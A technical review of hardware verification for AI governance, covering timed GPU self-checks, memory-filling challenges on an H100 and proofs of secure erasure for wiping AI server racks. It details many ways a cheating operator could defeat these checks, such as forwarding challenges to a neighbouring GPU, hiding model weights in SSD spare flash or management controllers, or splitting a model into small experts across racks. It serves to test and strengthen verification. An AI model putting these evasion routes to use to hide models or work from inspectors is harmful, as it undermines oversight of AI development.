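In *SAGE* (2023), the final version of the 2022 paper, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues ran a self-checking program on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The verifier was a program on the same server, running inside an enclave, a part of an Intel processor meant to protect its contents from all other software on the machine. The verifier sent random numbers to the GPU, timed how long it took to return a checksum, and calculated the same checksum on the server's processor.

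GPUs make this difficult because they normally run other threads while they wait for memory. A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and malware could use that time too. Ivanov and colleagues therefore gave the GPU enough work to fill almost every cycle. Their program ran 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 processors, used all the registers, and did additions and bit shifts while it waited for memory.

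The program also had to be as fast as the hardware allowed. Nvidia publishes little about the A100's machine code, so Ivanov and colleagues worked out the instruction format and built a tool to generate the code directly. Their code ran about 230% faster than the version from Nvidia's assembler. If they had based the deadline on Nvidia's version, a cheater with the faster code could have finished with about 70% of the time left.

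Over 100 honest runs, the checksum took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 496.4 milliseconds, and estimated that about 0.5% of honest runs would miss it. They then added one do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop. The average rose to 497.7 milliseconds, and even the fastest run, at 496.6 milliseconds, missed the deadline by 0.2 milliseconds.

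However, this test left out one of SAGE's main defences. A cheater can run an altered program in one part of memory while calculating the checksum over an intact copy in another. To prevent this, the full version of SAGE rewrites one of its own instructions in every round, using the current value of the checksum. A cheater would have to make the same change in both copies, which takes time.

The A100 has no command for discarding old instructions from its cache, so a rewritten instruction takes effect only after other code has pushed the old one out. Ivanov and colleagues had to lengthen the main loop from 428 to 8,342 instructions to overflow the cache. The GPU then waited so long for instructions that it reached only 75% of its peak speed, which leaves idle time for malware to use. They could bring it back to 100% by adding an inner loop, but the verifier then needed 8 minutes on an AMD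 processor, or 39 on an Intel one, to calculate the right answer, which they considered impractical.

The one-instruction test was not repeated on the longer loop, where an extra instruction's share of the work would be about one-twentieth as large. The 2022 version acknowledges that the longer loop makes inserted instructions harder to detect.

SAGE also reveals very little about what a GPU stores. Its checksum covers 512 kilobytes, about one part in 76,000 of the 40 gigabytes on the A100 that Ivanov and colleagues used. That is enough to protect the machine's owner from a remote attacker who has taken over the software, which is what SAGE was designed to do. Once the GPU passes, it agrees on an encryption key with the verifier and then accepts only commands that carry proof of that key.

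The verifier couldn't rely on the enclave in an AI data centre, because the owner may be the attacker and has physical access to the Intel processor. Monfared and colleagues also list several published attacks on this type of enclave, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

A device could also forward the challenge to an identical GPU in a neighbouring server and still return the checksum on time, because the deadline leaves about 2.3 milliseconds of slack, more than a thousand times the length of an RDMA round trip. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the run until the slack is smaller than the network delay, but they didn't test this. If the variation in run time shrank in proportion to the run, the checksum would have to finish within about a third of a millisecond. Some of the variation would probably remain, because starting a program on a GPU takes about 10 µs.

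### Forcing malware into slower memory

Another approach, Jakobsson and Johansson's memory-printing, leaves malware no room in fast memory. If the check uses all the RAM, malware can stay on the device only by moving to flash storage, which is slower to read. Proofs of secure erasure use the same limit on space, but memory-printing relies on timing to show that the malware has moved.

TrustCheckpoints, the system that Doku and Dinda built, does this with faster kinds of memory. They used a RockPro64, a small single-board computer with 192 kilobytes of SRAM (very fast memory) on its processor chip and 4 gigabytes of DRAM on separate chips. The device first restores a saved copy of its memory from a time when its owner knew it was clean. It then reads every word of the SRAM in a random order and updates a running result after each one:

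result = result × x + (word ⊕ mask), mod p.

Here p is a fixed prime number, x is a random number from the verifier, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The device calculates a new mask for each word from more of the verifier's random numbers, so it can't skip a word even when the word is predictably zero. It reads all the SRAM 500 times, with new masks on each pass, and a separate microcontroller measures how long this takes.

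Doku and Dinda chose this calculation because it addresses the worry about a faster program. Gligor and Woo had proved, on a simplified model of a computer, that any program giving the right result needs at least a certain amount of time and memory, except with negligible probability. The result depends on the word that malware in the SRAM replaced, so on every pass the malware has to bring that word back from slower memory when the check needs it, then put itself back in time to survive.

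In Doku and Dinda's tests, a check without malware took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 185 µs over 50 runs. Simulated malware that swapped one word with DRAM on every pass added about 4,000 µs. Swapping with a faster region of memory that the board uses for input and output added about 1,000 µs.

Both delays are well above the normal variation but tiny compared with the whole run. A program only 0.04% faster could hide the swap with DRAM, and one 0.01% faster could hide the swap with the faster region. Gligor and Woo's proof counts operations on a model, so it can't rule out such a small saving on a real chip. The check handles about 12.3 million words at 780 ns each, several times as long as a read from DRAM, so most of that time must go on something other than fetching data. A better program might reduce it, although Doku and Dinda argue that their code is the fastest possible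 because it has no wasted cycles.

A more careful attacker might also swap words faster. The simulated malware took 8 µs per pass to exchange one word with DRAM, although a DRAM access should take only a fraction of a microsecond. If each pass needed four accesses of 0.2 µs each, the attack would add 400 µs over the whole run, about twice the standard deviation. The attacker could also avoid watching every read, because the check uses the same order in all 500 passes and the method that generates this order is reversible. Malware could therefore calculate in advance when the check will reach its word.

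The reported error rates leave it unclear how often the check would fail in practice. Doku and Dinda tried three rules for flagging suspicious runs, and none missed an attack. Two produced no false alarms, while the third flagged 9% of honest runs when they tuned it to catch the faster attack. But they had only 50 honest runs, so the true false-alarm rate for those two rules could be as high as about 6%. One of the two is also supposed to flag the most extreme 5% of honest runs, so it should have flagged a few of the runs they used to set it.

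Doku and Dinda also made conditions favourable by disabling interrupts during the check. They recommend fixing the clock speed, cooling the processor and turning off other devices, because overheating can slow a run by tens of milliseconds, several times the delay the attack causes.

They also ran the check over the board's entire memory, including its 4 gigabytes of DRAM. A single pass took almost 29 minutes. When they added one read and write of 512 bytes to a flash card, the average time rose by 3.6 seconds. A flash card normally needs hundreds of times less than that for so little data, so most of the delay probably came from something else, such as starting up the card. One of their two statistical tests found a clear difference between the honest and the altered runs, while the other gave a p-value of 0.097, which is not significant by the usual standard.

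To save time, TrustCheckpoints suggests checking only the SRAM, then letting the program stored there check the DRAM and erase whatever is unused. This works if, as the paper assumes, the verifier has the device in hand and knows that nobody has modified the hardware. In an AI data centre, a compromised processor could pass the SRAM check and then fail to erase the DRAM.

### Sixty gigabytes on an H100

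Monfared and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a memory challenge for AI hardware. They placed 60 gigabytes of random data in the HBM of an Nvidia H100 and timed the GPU's answers to questions about it. For comparison, they then put the data in the server's ordinary memory, so the GPU had to read it over PCIe.

Each challenge begins with fresh random numbers, which the GPU combines with the stored data using Argon2id, a hash function designed to make passwords harder to guess by using a lot of memory. Each Argon2id calculation fills a working area, 1 megabyte in this experiment, and uses what it has just calculated to choose which part to read next. The GPU runs many of these calculations at once and mixes the stored data into each of them, then hashes all the results together and returns a single short answer.

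Over 550 measurements, the answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory than when it was in HBM, and the two sets of response times didn't overlap. That difference is 7,000 times the 50 µs of jitter that a distant verifier might face. Monfared and colleagues could still clearly tell the two locations apart when they ran the test remotely, and when they had the GPU read the data shortly before the challenge, which made its answers faster.

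It's unclear how much of the data the GPU read for each answer. The PCIe connection of an H100 carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second, so reading all 60 gigabytes over it would take more than 0.9 seconds. In a gap of 350 milliseconds, it could carry at most about 22 gigabytes. Either the typical gap was much larger than 350 milliseconds or the GPU read only part of the data.

### Running a language model at the same time

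Monfared and colleagues repeated the test while the H100 was running language models of different sizes. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed more HBM than was available and pushed some of the challenge data into the server's memory, which made the answers visibly slower. An operator who wanted to pass would have to keep the data in HBM, which would slow the model down.

A smaller model would cause no such conflict. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so 60 gigabytes of challenge data leave about 20 free. An undeclared model with 8 billion parameters could run in that space while the GPU passed every challenge. To rule this out, the verifier would have to fill the rest of the HBM.

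The test would also be a burden on an honest operator. Monfared and colleagues measured its overheads for ten minutes with language models running throughout. The test had a negligible effect on the GPU's power use and on how fast the models produced text, because the GPU did no extra work between challenges. But the challenge data permanently occupied three-quarters of the HBM. Cankaya thinks a verification system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The test could come closer to that if the verifier ran it occasionally, or asked about the weights of a declared model instead of random data.

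The same study included three other tests, which check how busy a GPU is instead of what it stores. In the first, the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target; in the second, it repeatedly squares a large number; and in the third, it multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Unlike the memory test, they used noticeably more power and slowed the models down.

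The hash search is also an imprecise test, because finding a suitable input is a matter of luck. The standard deviation of a single search's time is as large as the average time, so averaging 20 searches, about the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, still leaves an uncertainty of about 22%. A hidden program that took up 10% of the GPU would be hard to notice with so few searches. Repeated squaring gave much steadier times.

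### Catching a cheater who moves less data

Moving all 60 gigabytes out of HBM is the easiest form of cheating to detect. A prover could instead move 1% of the data, or 600 megabytes. If the delay shrinks in proportion, the answer would arrive only about 3.5 milliseconds late. The only small amount Monfared and colleagues tested was the data that Qwen2.5-72B displaced, and they don't report how much honest response times vary. A prover could also hide some of the delay by reading from both memories at once, as with other bandwidth tests.

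Data hidden on another GPU would be harder to detect than data hidden in the server's memory. NVLink on an H100 carries about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, seven times as much as PCIe. If bandwidth alone determines the delay, fetching the data from a neighbouring GPU would add about 45 milliseconds instead of 350. A verifier that set its deadline halfway between the two measured sets of response times would accept those answers.

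Forwarding the whole challenge to an identical GPU would be faster still, and Monfared and colleagues accept that their test can't prevent this. They do try to rule out other kinds of hardware. Different GPU models round numbers slightly differently, so the GPU runs a fixed series of calculations that produces a pattern of rounding errors specific to its model. It then uses a hash of this pattern to scramble the challenge data. But because the calculations are the same every time, a prover could run them once on an approved GPU, save the pattern and use it on any other machine. Monfared and colleagues say that this is "not a secure binding".

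The timing of the challenges also helps a cheater. After each challenge, the verifier waits a random time of up to 120 seconds, with every length equally likely. A prover that uses the HBM for something else during the first 10 seconds, then copies the data back, has only an 8% chance of being challenged in that time. If it does this after every challenge, it has about an even chance of getting through eight rounds. Monfared and colleagues considered exponentially distributed waiting times but saw no practical advantage in them. With the same 60-second average, though, exponential waits would raise the chance of detection in those 10 seconds to 15%, because the risk of a challenge would stay constant instead of starting low and rising.

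Monfared and colleagues don't propose a deadline, and they leave the rates of false alarms and missed cheating to future work. Even if all 550 measurements had been honest and none had been late, they would be too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 0.5%. With one challenge per minute on average, that rate would mean about seven false alarms per GPU per day. Cankaya argues that a verification system needs testing to find out what typically causes false alarms, and that both sides should agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

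### What the experiments left untested

In all three studies, the people who designed the check also chose the attacks. The table shows which forms of cheating they tried on real hardware.

| Form of cheating | Ivanov and colleagues (A100) | Doku and Dinda (RockPro64) | Monfared and colleagues (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding code to the check | One instruction, with a main defence turned off | Code to swap one word per pass | Not tested |
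| Keeping data in slower memory on the same machine | Not tested | One word | All the data, or whatever a large model displaced |
| Using a faster program | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fetching data from another machine | Not tested | Ruled out by assumption | Not tested |
| Forwarding the question to another machine | Discussed but not tested | Ruled out by assumption | Accepted if the GPU is the same model |
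| Modifying the hardware | Ruled out by assumption | Ruled out by assumption | Considered possible but not tested |

None of these setups could have detected a question forwarded to a neighbouring server. Forwarding adds 1 to 2 µs, which is about 1/100 of the standard deviation in timing on the RockPro64, the device with the most precise timing relative to the length of the run. On the A100, the added delay is less than 1/400 of the standard deviation.

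## How can full memory rule out hidden storage?

The test by Monfared and colleagues left about 20 gigabytes of the GPU's memory free, enough for an undeclared model. To leave no such room, the verifier has to make the prover fill all the memory it could use. The step from "the memory is full" to "nothing is hidden" then rests on four premises:

- The verifier knows how much data the machines inside the perimeter can hold.
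- The prover can't compress the fill, or rebuild missing parts of it before the deadline.
- Random questions show that nearly all of the fill is there.
- Nothing outside the perimeter can supply the answers.

If all four are true, the space left for hidden data is at most

U + f × F,

where F is the size of the fill, f is the largest share of it that could be missing without the verifier noticing, and U is all the memory that the fill doesn't cover.

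Suppose a rack has 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 19,200 gigabytes in all. The software takes up 1 gigabyte, and the prover fills the rest. With about 88,400 random questions, the verifier has a 99% chance of noticing if 1 gigabyte of the fill is missing. A prover hiding more than 2 gigabytes would have at most a 1% chance of passing.

The sampling formula depends on the share of memory that is missing, and a file of a given size is a smaller share of a larger memory. A check with 459 questions, which usually finds a 1% gap, has only a 32% chance of detecting that 16 gigabytes are missing from this rack, enough space for a model with 8 billion parameters. Doubling the number of GPUs inside the perimeter doubles the number of questions needed to find the same file.

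The verifier can't rely on the machines for the capacity figure, because the prover controls what they report. Published specifications help only if the hardware matches them. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB300 generation has 288 gigabytes of HBM per GPU because it uses stacks of 12 memory layers instead of 8. If a prover had the taller stacks fitted to GPUs that it declared as 192-gigabyte models, each GPU would have 96 gigabytes that the verifier never asked about. Counting GPUs wouldn't reveal this, so the verifier would have to look inside a random sample.

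The fill also has to differ from one GPU to the next. If every GPU in the rack were supposed to hold the same 192 gigabytes, one GPU could answer for all of them, leaving the memory of the other 99 free. The verifier can prevent this by giving each GPU its own seed.

### Why everything must be full at once

Suppose a server has two 1-terabyte drives, A and B, and the prover wants to keep a 200-gigabyte checkpoint. The verifier tests one drive at a time.

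1. The prover keeps the checkpoint on drive B and fills drive A. Drive A passes the test.
2. The prover copies the checkpoint from B to A, overwriting a fifth of A's fill.
3. The prover fills drive B. Drive B passes the test.

Each drive was full when the verifier tested it, but the checkpoint survived. If the verifier has both drives filled at the same time, the prover would have to fit 2.2 terabytes of data into 2 terabytes of space to keep the checkpoint. Wherever it stores the checkpoint, 10% of the fill is missing, and 44 random questions give the verifier a 99% chance of finding the gap.

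The questions must also switch unpredictably between the drives. If the verifier finished with A before starting on B, the prover could move the checkpoint from B to A in between and, given enough time, rebuild the missing part of B's fill from the seed. samdorey therefore has the prover fill all memory and disk space before the verifier picks random positions from both.

Filling everything together also keeps the prover from gaining space through virtual memory. An operating system may silently move part of the DRAM's fill to disk, but that data then takes up space the disk's own fill needs.

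As samdorey points out, a prover could also move data between compute trays, the slide-in units that hold a rack's processors, and the verifier might not be able to see that traffic. How much memory has to be full at once depends on which connections the verifier can monitor. If network taps record everything that passes between racks, the verifier can wipe one rack at a time, because moving a checkpoint into a freshly wiped rack would leave hashes that the prover has to explain. If the racks share an unmonitored network, the verifier has to fill them all together, and none of them can do other work during that time.

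### One deadline, two jobs

A deadline must be too short for the prover to rebuild missing blocks, and it may also need to be too short to fetch them. Rebuilding and fetching take very different amounts of time, so a deadline that prevents one may not prevent the other.

samdorey assumes a deadline of 1 millisecond. The server's main processor can compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 before the deadline. The fill makes a cheater compute at least 65,536 hashes to restore a missing block, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds. A prover that rebuilds the block is therefore too late.

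A prover has plenty of time to fetch the block. An RDMA read takes 1 to 2 µs, so the prover could make at least 500 in a row before the deadline. It could also read the block from an ordinary SSD in that time.

samdorey calls 1 millisecond a safe overestimate, since network equipment in a modern data centre adds only microseconds. For rebuilding, that is right. A verifier that overestimates how long a cheater has will choose a fill that takes longer to rebuild. For fetching, the error goes in the prover's favour, because any time beyond what an honest reply needs is time for a detour.

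A verifier that keeps the 1-millisecond deadline therefore has to prevent fetching in another way, either by cutting the fast links or by filling all the storage the server can reach. Once that storage is full, a neighbouring server can store a missing block only by dropping one of its own, so the total amount missing stays the same and it no longer matters which machine answers.

However, connected machines can also help one another compute. The figure of 40,900 hashes is for the server's main processor, and a GPU might be faster. To keep either processor from rebuilding the other's data in time, samdorey uses two hash functions. The fill in DRAM and on the SSDs uses one based on AES, an encryption method for which the main processor has special instructions. The fill in HBM uses BLAKE3, which runs well on GPUs.

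A custom chip might still beat both, since this fill leaves only 0.6 milliseconds between the deadline and the fastest expected rebuild.

### Memory that escapes the count

A server that has followed every instruction still has memory that the fill doesn't cover. The table lists the main places where data could survive.

| Where data could stay | Possible size | How the verifier can deal with it |
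|---|---|---|
| Operating system, drivers and working space | under 1 GiB expected | Limit the size by requiring minimal software |
| Registers and caches | 5 GB across 100 GPUs, at 50 MB each | Limit the size using the chip's specifications, or fill them too |
| Firmware chips | about 40 MB per server | Limit the size, and inspect the contents |
| Management controllers | 8 to 9 GB per server | Remove or fill them, or count all of it as possible hiding space |
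| Network cards and switches | varies | Remove them, or keep them outside the perimeter |
| Spare flash in SSDs | about 100 GB per terabyte | Remove the SSDs |
| Undeclared chips and memory modules | no fixed limit | Physical inspection |

The program that writes the fill takes up memory itself, as do the drivers it depends on and the working space it needs to compute the labels. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, samdorey filled more than 1,900 megabytes. To fill that much, the program had to run as part of the operating system's core, because Linux may shut down an ordinary program that takes too much memory. Mistakes about which areas were safe to overwrite crashed the machine.

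For an AI server, samdorey expects a minimal version of Linux to bring the unwiped memory below 1 GiB in total, but hasn't yet measured this with GPU drivers included. If that total applies to each tray rather than the whole rack, a rack of 18 trays could have up to 18 GiB left, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model split across the trays.

Caches look negligible on one chip but add up across many chips in the same way. Cankaya mentions unpublished work on a method that fills caches along with DRAM and HBM.

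Firmware, the software built into a device, takes up little space. Dell's list of memory in its PowerEdge R750xa server shows 32 megabytes for the BIOS, which starts the machine, and two further chips of 4 megabytes. The management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff operate the server remotely, is a larger problem. Dell lists 8 gigabytes of flash for the one in its PowerEdge XE8545, and the R750xa's controller has the same amount plus 1 gigabyte of DRAM. Twenty-five such servers, with four GPUs each, would have 200 gigabytes of flash in their controllers alone.

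These Dell lists omit parts that aren't soldered to the motherboard, such as storage controllers, so the real totals may be higher. The verifier can't simply unplug the listed parts, because they are soldered on. It could write a separate filling program for each kind of controller, or require boards without that much flash. Newer equipment still has such parts, and SemiAnalysis includes both management controllers and network cards in its parts list for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks.

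samdorey leaves open how to wipe network switches. Unplugging a switch during the test stops it from answering questions, but it could keep a file and hand it back afterwards. If the verifier treats the switch as outside the perimeter and puts a tap on its connection to the servers, the returning file at least has to pass a monitored point.

Spare flash is the largest known gap. An SSD contains more flash than it offers to the computer, because the drive needs spare blocks to replace worn-out ones and to reorganise its data. Filling the drive in the normal way doesn't fill this reserve. e-siber's *SSDs Don't Actually Delete the Data You Think They're Deleting* gives 1.1 terabytes of flash as typical for a 1-terabyte drive. This is a blog's rule of thumb, so a verifier would need the figure for each drive model. On a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage, the size that samdorey uses, a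 10% reserve would be 1.5 terabytes.

*Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, explains that drives have a Sanitize command meant to erase all physical locations, including ones that an ordinary overwrite may miss. The verifier can rely on this command only if it trusts the drive, because the drive's own firmware carries out the command, and the prover may have replaced that firmware with a version that skips the blocks it wants to keep. The verifier could open the drive and count its chips to learn how much spare flash there is, but a confirmed 1.5 terabytes would still be far too much to allow.

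Somebody has to open the servers and check what is inside to find undeclared chips. Other verification methods depend on this too. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could account for a prover's computation, but they assume the verifier has separately established how many chips the prover has. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not cover undeclared computing resources.

### How much leftover space is too much?

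*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online post about enforcing limits on AI development, puts the requirement at more than 99.99% of the memory in a server rack. It considers a 1-gigabyte model hidden in a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each:

1 / (100 × 192) ≈ 0.005%.

Erasing exactly 99.99% would leave 1.92 gigabytes, so a verifier worried about a model that small would have to erase more. The table compares several kinds of hidden data with the same rack. The last row assumes 14 bytes per parameter, which is typical of a checkpoint that also stores what the training program needs to resume.

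| Hidden data | Size | Share of the rack |
|---|---|---|
| Update with 200 million parameters, 16-bit | 0.4 GB | 0.002% |
| Model with 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 1 GB | 0.005% |
| One of 32 parts of a 100 GB model | about 3 GB | 0.016% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, 16-bit | 16 GB | 0.08% |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, 16-bit | 140 GB | 0.7% |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 5% |
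| Training checkpoint, 1 trillion parameters | 14,000 GB | 73% |

A prover trying to preserve a large training run would fail even if the wipe missed 1% of the rack. The stricter requirement matters for small models, parts of larger ones, and updates, which are sets of changes to an existing model and can be far smaller than the model. After a wipe, the prover reloads an approved model, and a hidden update of 0.4 gigabytes could then turn it into a different one.

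The 3-gigabyte row comes from the same post, which cites research that split a model into 32 independent parts, called experts. A prover could hide one expert in each of 32 racks. The post also discusses experts of only 5 megabytes, but reports no known example of a near-frontier model divided into the roughly 20,000 pieces this would take. If someone did this, each piece could fit on a chip with the capacity of the R750xa's BIOS flash, and no realistic wipe would remove them all.

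An agreement would also do better to set the limit in gigabytes than as a percentage, because a percentage allows more hidden data as memory grows. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes per GPU, which SemiAnalysis says the Rubin generation keeps, so 0.01% of the memory in 100 GPUs is 2.9 gigabytes. The hardware news site Wccftech puts the fast memory in a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs at 30 terabytes, and 0.01% of that is 3 gigabytes, the size of one whole expert. Counting the rack's SSDs too, samdorey estimates about 500 terabytes, and 0.01% of that is 50 gigabytes.

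The mathematics of the fill doesn't yet meet the 0.005% tolerance either. For a fill computed from a seed, Bursuc and colleagues' proof leaves a gap of about 15% of a large server's memory, which is about 3,000 times the tolerance.

When the verifier sends random data, the gap across the rack is 75 gigabytes with 32-byte blocks and should shrink to about 0.6 gigabytes with 4-kilobyte blocks.

People working on these measures disagree about whether wipes are practical. The same post originally called them "maybe impractical", mainly because of hidden firmware and uncertainty about the prover's hardware. A later note in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says its proposed measures could feasibly be developed at short notice. But the two it singles out as probably workable are recomputing a sample of outputs and "proof of memory", which checks that declared work accounts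 for most of the memory in use. Proof of memory needs to cover only 95% of that memory because it is meant to limit how much secret work a rack can do, whereas a wipe has to prevent even one file from surviving.

Amodo Design, where samdorey's experiments took place, seems unsure as well. It reviewed the engineering needed for *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's recommended plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the software project *Fides*, the company graded memory wipes "uncertain" in that review.

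### Keeping SSDs out of the racks

samdorey asks what a data centre would look like if its storage were separate from the compute trays. The verifier could allow SSDs only outside the racks it wipes. Each rack would then contain processors, DRAM and HBM, and would load its software and model weights over the network. On a small scale, the Raspberry Pi in samdorey's experiment already started this way, with its operating system arriving over the network instead of from a memory card.

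This removes the spare flash from the rack, so the verifier no longer has to trust a drive's firmware. It also removes the slowest part of the fill. Most of the remaining memory loses its contents without power, so the verifier could cut the power after the test. That would clear registers and caches that the fill may not have reached, as long as the power stayed off long enough for the remaining charge to drain and no hidden battery kept the chips running.

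But the prover can now hide the model in the storage servers, either on an ordinary drive under a false name or in spare flash that nobody can read from outside. The prover can't run it there without suitable processors, so the verifier can try to stop it at the connection between storage and racks. After each wipe, a device on that connection would have to hash everything that enters the rack and check the hashes against a list of approved files. The device has to keep up with the connection, which at 50 gigabytes per second can load a 1-terabyte model in 20 seconds.

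The prover could also cheat during the test by having a rack fetch data from the storage servers. Even an ordinary SSD could return a block over the network well within a 1-millisecond deadline. The verifier therefore has to disconnect the storage until the test ends, or record the traffic and make the prover account for it.

This arrangement suits racks that answer users' requests, because they load a model once and then handle mostly text. A training run repeatedly writes checkpoints, and each 14-terabyte checkpoint would take nearly five minutes to cross a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection. Cankaya expects that taps on such storage networks would have to sample the traffic at random because there is too much to record in full. Sampling could miss a small hidden file on its way back into a rack.

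Moving the SSDs also leaves some flash behind. A rack of 25 servers like Dell's would still have 200 gigabytes of it in its management controllers, and data stored there would survive both the power cut and a fill of the main memory.

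## How long does it take to fill and check an AI server?

samdorey estimates that wiping a GB200 system would take about 24 hours with its disks, while a single compute tray would take 43 minutes without them. Both estimates scale up tests on other hardware, and neither includes the time the verifier needs to ask its questions.

### Sending the fill or computing it

Sending enough data to fill the 500 terabytes of memory and storage in a GB200 rack would take about 2.8 hours over a 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. If each tray instead computes its own fill from a seed, all the trays can work at once, but each has to compute hundreds or thousands of labels for every one it keeps. samdorey chose this method to avoid a network bottleneck.

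Sending the fill looks faster if the disks are left out. The 30 terabytes of fast memory that Wccftech gives for a GB200 rack would cross one 400-gigabit link in 10 minutes. If each of the rack's 18 trays had its own link, the transfer would take 33 seconds. Random data also leaves a much smaller gap in the security proof than a computed fill does. Sending the fill is difficult because the verifier needs a device that can produce random data at 50 gigabytes per second and a fast link from it to the servers.

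Cankaya expects filling and checking the DRAM and HBM of a whole pod, a unit of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, to take tens of minutes with either method. That fits the link speed, because one 400-gigabit-per-second link can deliver 90 terabytes in half an hour, enough to fill the memory of three GB200 racks with 216 GPUs in total. He expects SSDs to take hours.

Cankaya mentions an unpublished method for filling caches along with DRAM and HBM, a project called computational accounting. It would send the data that fills the memory, and the questions come over the network from a device much like a network tap. His paper of 23 June 2026 lists this work as soon to be published and gives no measurements from it.

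*notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a related idea for GPUs, called "memory exhaustion protocols". Under its first attempt at a definition, a prover who computes anything except the agreed task at any point during the protocol must be likely to get reported. The note describes this definition as a bit too restrictive. A wipe only has to stop data from surviving, which is easier.

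### What happened on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared the two methods on real hardware by programming seven erasure protocols into three Texas Instruments microcontrollers with clock speeds of 16 to 48 MHz. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier and communicated over Bluetooth. They erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes on each chip, because erasing more risked overwriting memory the program was using.

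Three of the protocols came from Bursuc and colleagues: the one that sends random data, the one that uses a large graph, and the light version. The table gives the total time for each with the hash function that was fastest on that chip.

| Chip and amount erased | Random data sent | Large graph | Light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5529, 2 KB | 6.8 s | 31.1 s | 18.3 s |
| FR5994, 2 KB | 6.8 s | 13.3 s | 9.3 s |
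| CC2652, 8 KB | 29.7 s | 8.7 s | 7.2 s |

Sending the data was faster on the two slower chips, but the CC2652 did better by computing it because it has a faster processor and a built-in SHA-256 circuit. Its newer version of Bluetooth also added more overhead to every message. Gil-Pons and colleagues conclude that sending as little data as possible isn't always best, and the estimates for a GB200's fast memory support that conclusion.

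The choice of hash function made an even bigger difference. On the FR5994, computing the large graph took 8.6 seconds with a hash that used the chip's AES circuit, and 218.7 seconds with Ascon, a function the US standards agency NIST selected for small devices. On the CC2652, the AES-based hash was seven times slower than SHA-256 run in hardware. An operator would therefore have to test several functions on each type of machine.

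The timed questions were slow too. Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 rounds, enough to show that at least 90% of the memory was erased, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheater would pass. The light version took 7.2 seconds on the CC2652. Filling the memory took only 0.6 seconds of that, and most of the rest went on communication, at roughly 93 milliseconds per round. Covering 99% of the memory would take hundreds of rounds, which they judged inefficient.

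Rounds that slow also make it hard to enforce a deadline. The CC2652 computed about 20,000 hashes per second during the light version's fill, so it could do the 16 hashes needed to restore a missing label in less than a millisecond. The verifier would have to notice that delay in a 93-millisecond exchange over Bluetooth. Gil-Pons and colleagues built their versions to test performance, so they measured how long the protocols take, but not whether a verifier could catch a cheater over this connection.

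### Filling a Raspberry Pi

Amodo Design's test on the Raspberry Pi 5 also included an SSD. The engineers removed so much of the operating system that it couldn't drive a display, so they followed the program's progress through a serial cable. The program on the Pi and the verifier's program used the same code for the graph and the hashes, so that both would compute the same labels.

The program filled the whole drive and more than 1,900 megabytes of RAM. The first version was slow because it used only one processor core. The engineers then had several cores work on different parts of the graph, and used processor instructions that perform the same operation on several pieces of data at once. They also saved space by storing each node's number and list of parents where its label would go. The program overwrote them with the label once it had computed it.

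samdorey doesn't say how long the Pi took. This test is evidence that software can fill nearly all of a real machine's memory, but the speed estimates come from a different machine.

### Choosing a hash for the CPU and the GPU

That machine had a 32-core AMD EPYC 9335 processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. Because labels are hashes of short inputs and most hash functions are better suited to longer data, samdorey timed several functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes.

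BLAKE3 was the only function that made sense on the GPU. On the CPU, SipHash and the AES-based Dual-AES-PRF were both faster than BLAKE3 and SHA.

A faster hash helps a cheater as well as an honest prover. If hashing becomes twice as fast, a cheater can compute twice as many hashes before the deadline, so restoring each missing label must require twice as many. By Bursuc and colleagues' formula, this adds only about 12% to the hashing during the fill, so the fill still takes 44% less time.

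Dual-AES-PRF may have a weakness because the prover needs its key to compute the labels. It is a pseudo-random function built from AES-128-CBC-MAC, and the output of such functions is normally guaranteed to look random only to people who don't know the key. Anyone with an AES key can also run AES backwards. With ordinary CBC-MAC, someone who knows the key, the output and all but one block of the input can calculate the missing block. If something similar worked here, a cheater might recover a deleted label from a later one, which the pebbling game doesn't allow. samdorey states that the function behaves randomly enough, but doesn't prove it. Before a verifier relied on the function, somebody would need to analyse its security against a prover who knows the key.

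### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

A memory of 130 GiB holds about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. If a single graph covers all of it, the prover has to compute 9.1 trillion labels, or more than 2,000 for each one it keeps. The rest are intermediate values that it overwrites along the way. samdorey measured 40.9 million hashes per second for Dual-AES-PRF. At that speed, computing all the labels would take about 61 hours.

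Such a large graph gives far more protection than the verifier needs. A cheater has time for only 40,900 hashes (q) before the 1-millisecond deadline. The construction requires γ to be a power of two, so samdorey set it to 65,536, the next one above q. A graph with this γ stores 65,536 labels, which take up 2 megabytes.

The prover can therefore split the 130 GiB into 66,560 chunks and compute a separate graph for each. Smaller graphs need less scaffolding, so each stored label takes about 550 hashes by Bursuc and colleagues' formula, roughly a quarter as many as before. At the same speed, the fill would take about 16 hours.

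The rest of the saving comes from computing many chunks at once, which is possible because the chunks don't depend on each other. samdorey used 32 threads on the CPU, while the GPU filled its own memory with γ set to 32,768. Several GPU threads worked together on each graph, which also reduced the temporary space they needed. Scaling the results to the memory sizes in a GB200 tray gives 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes.

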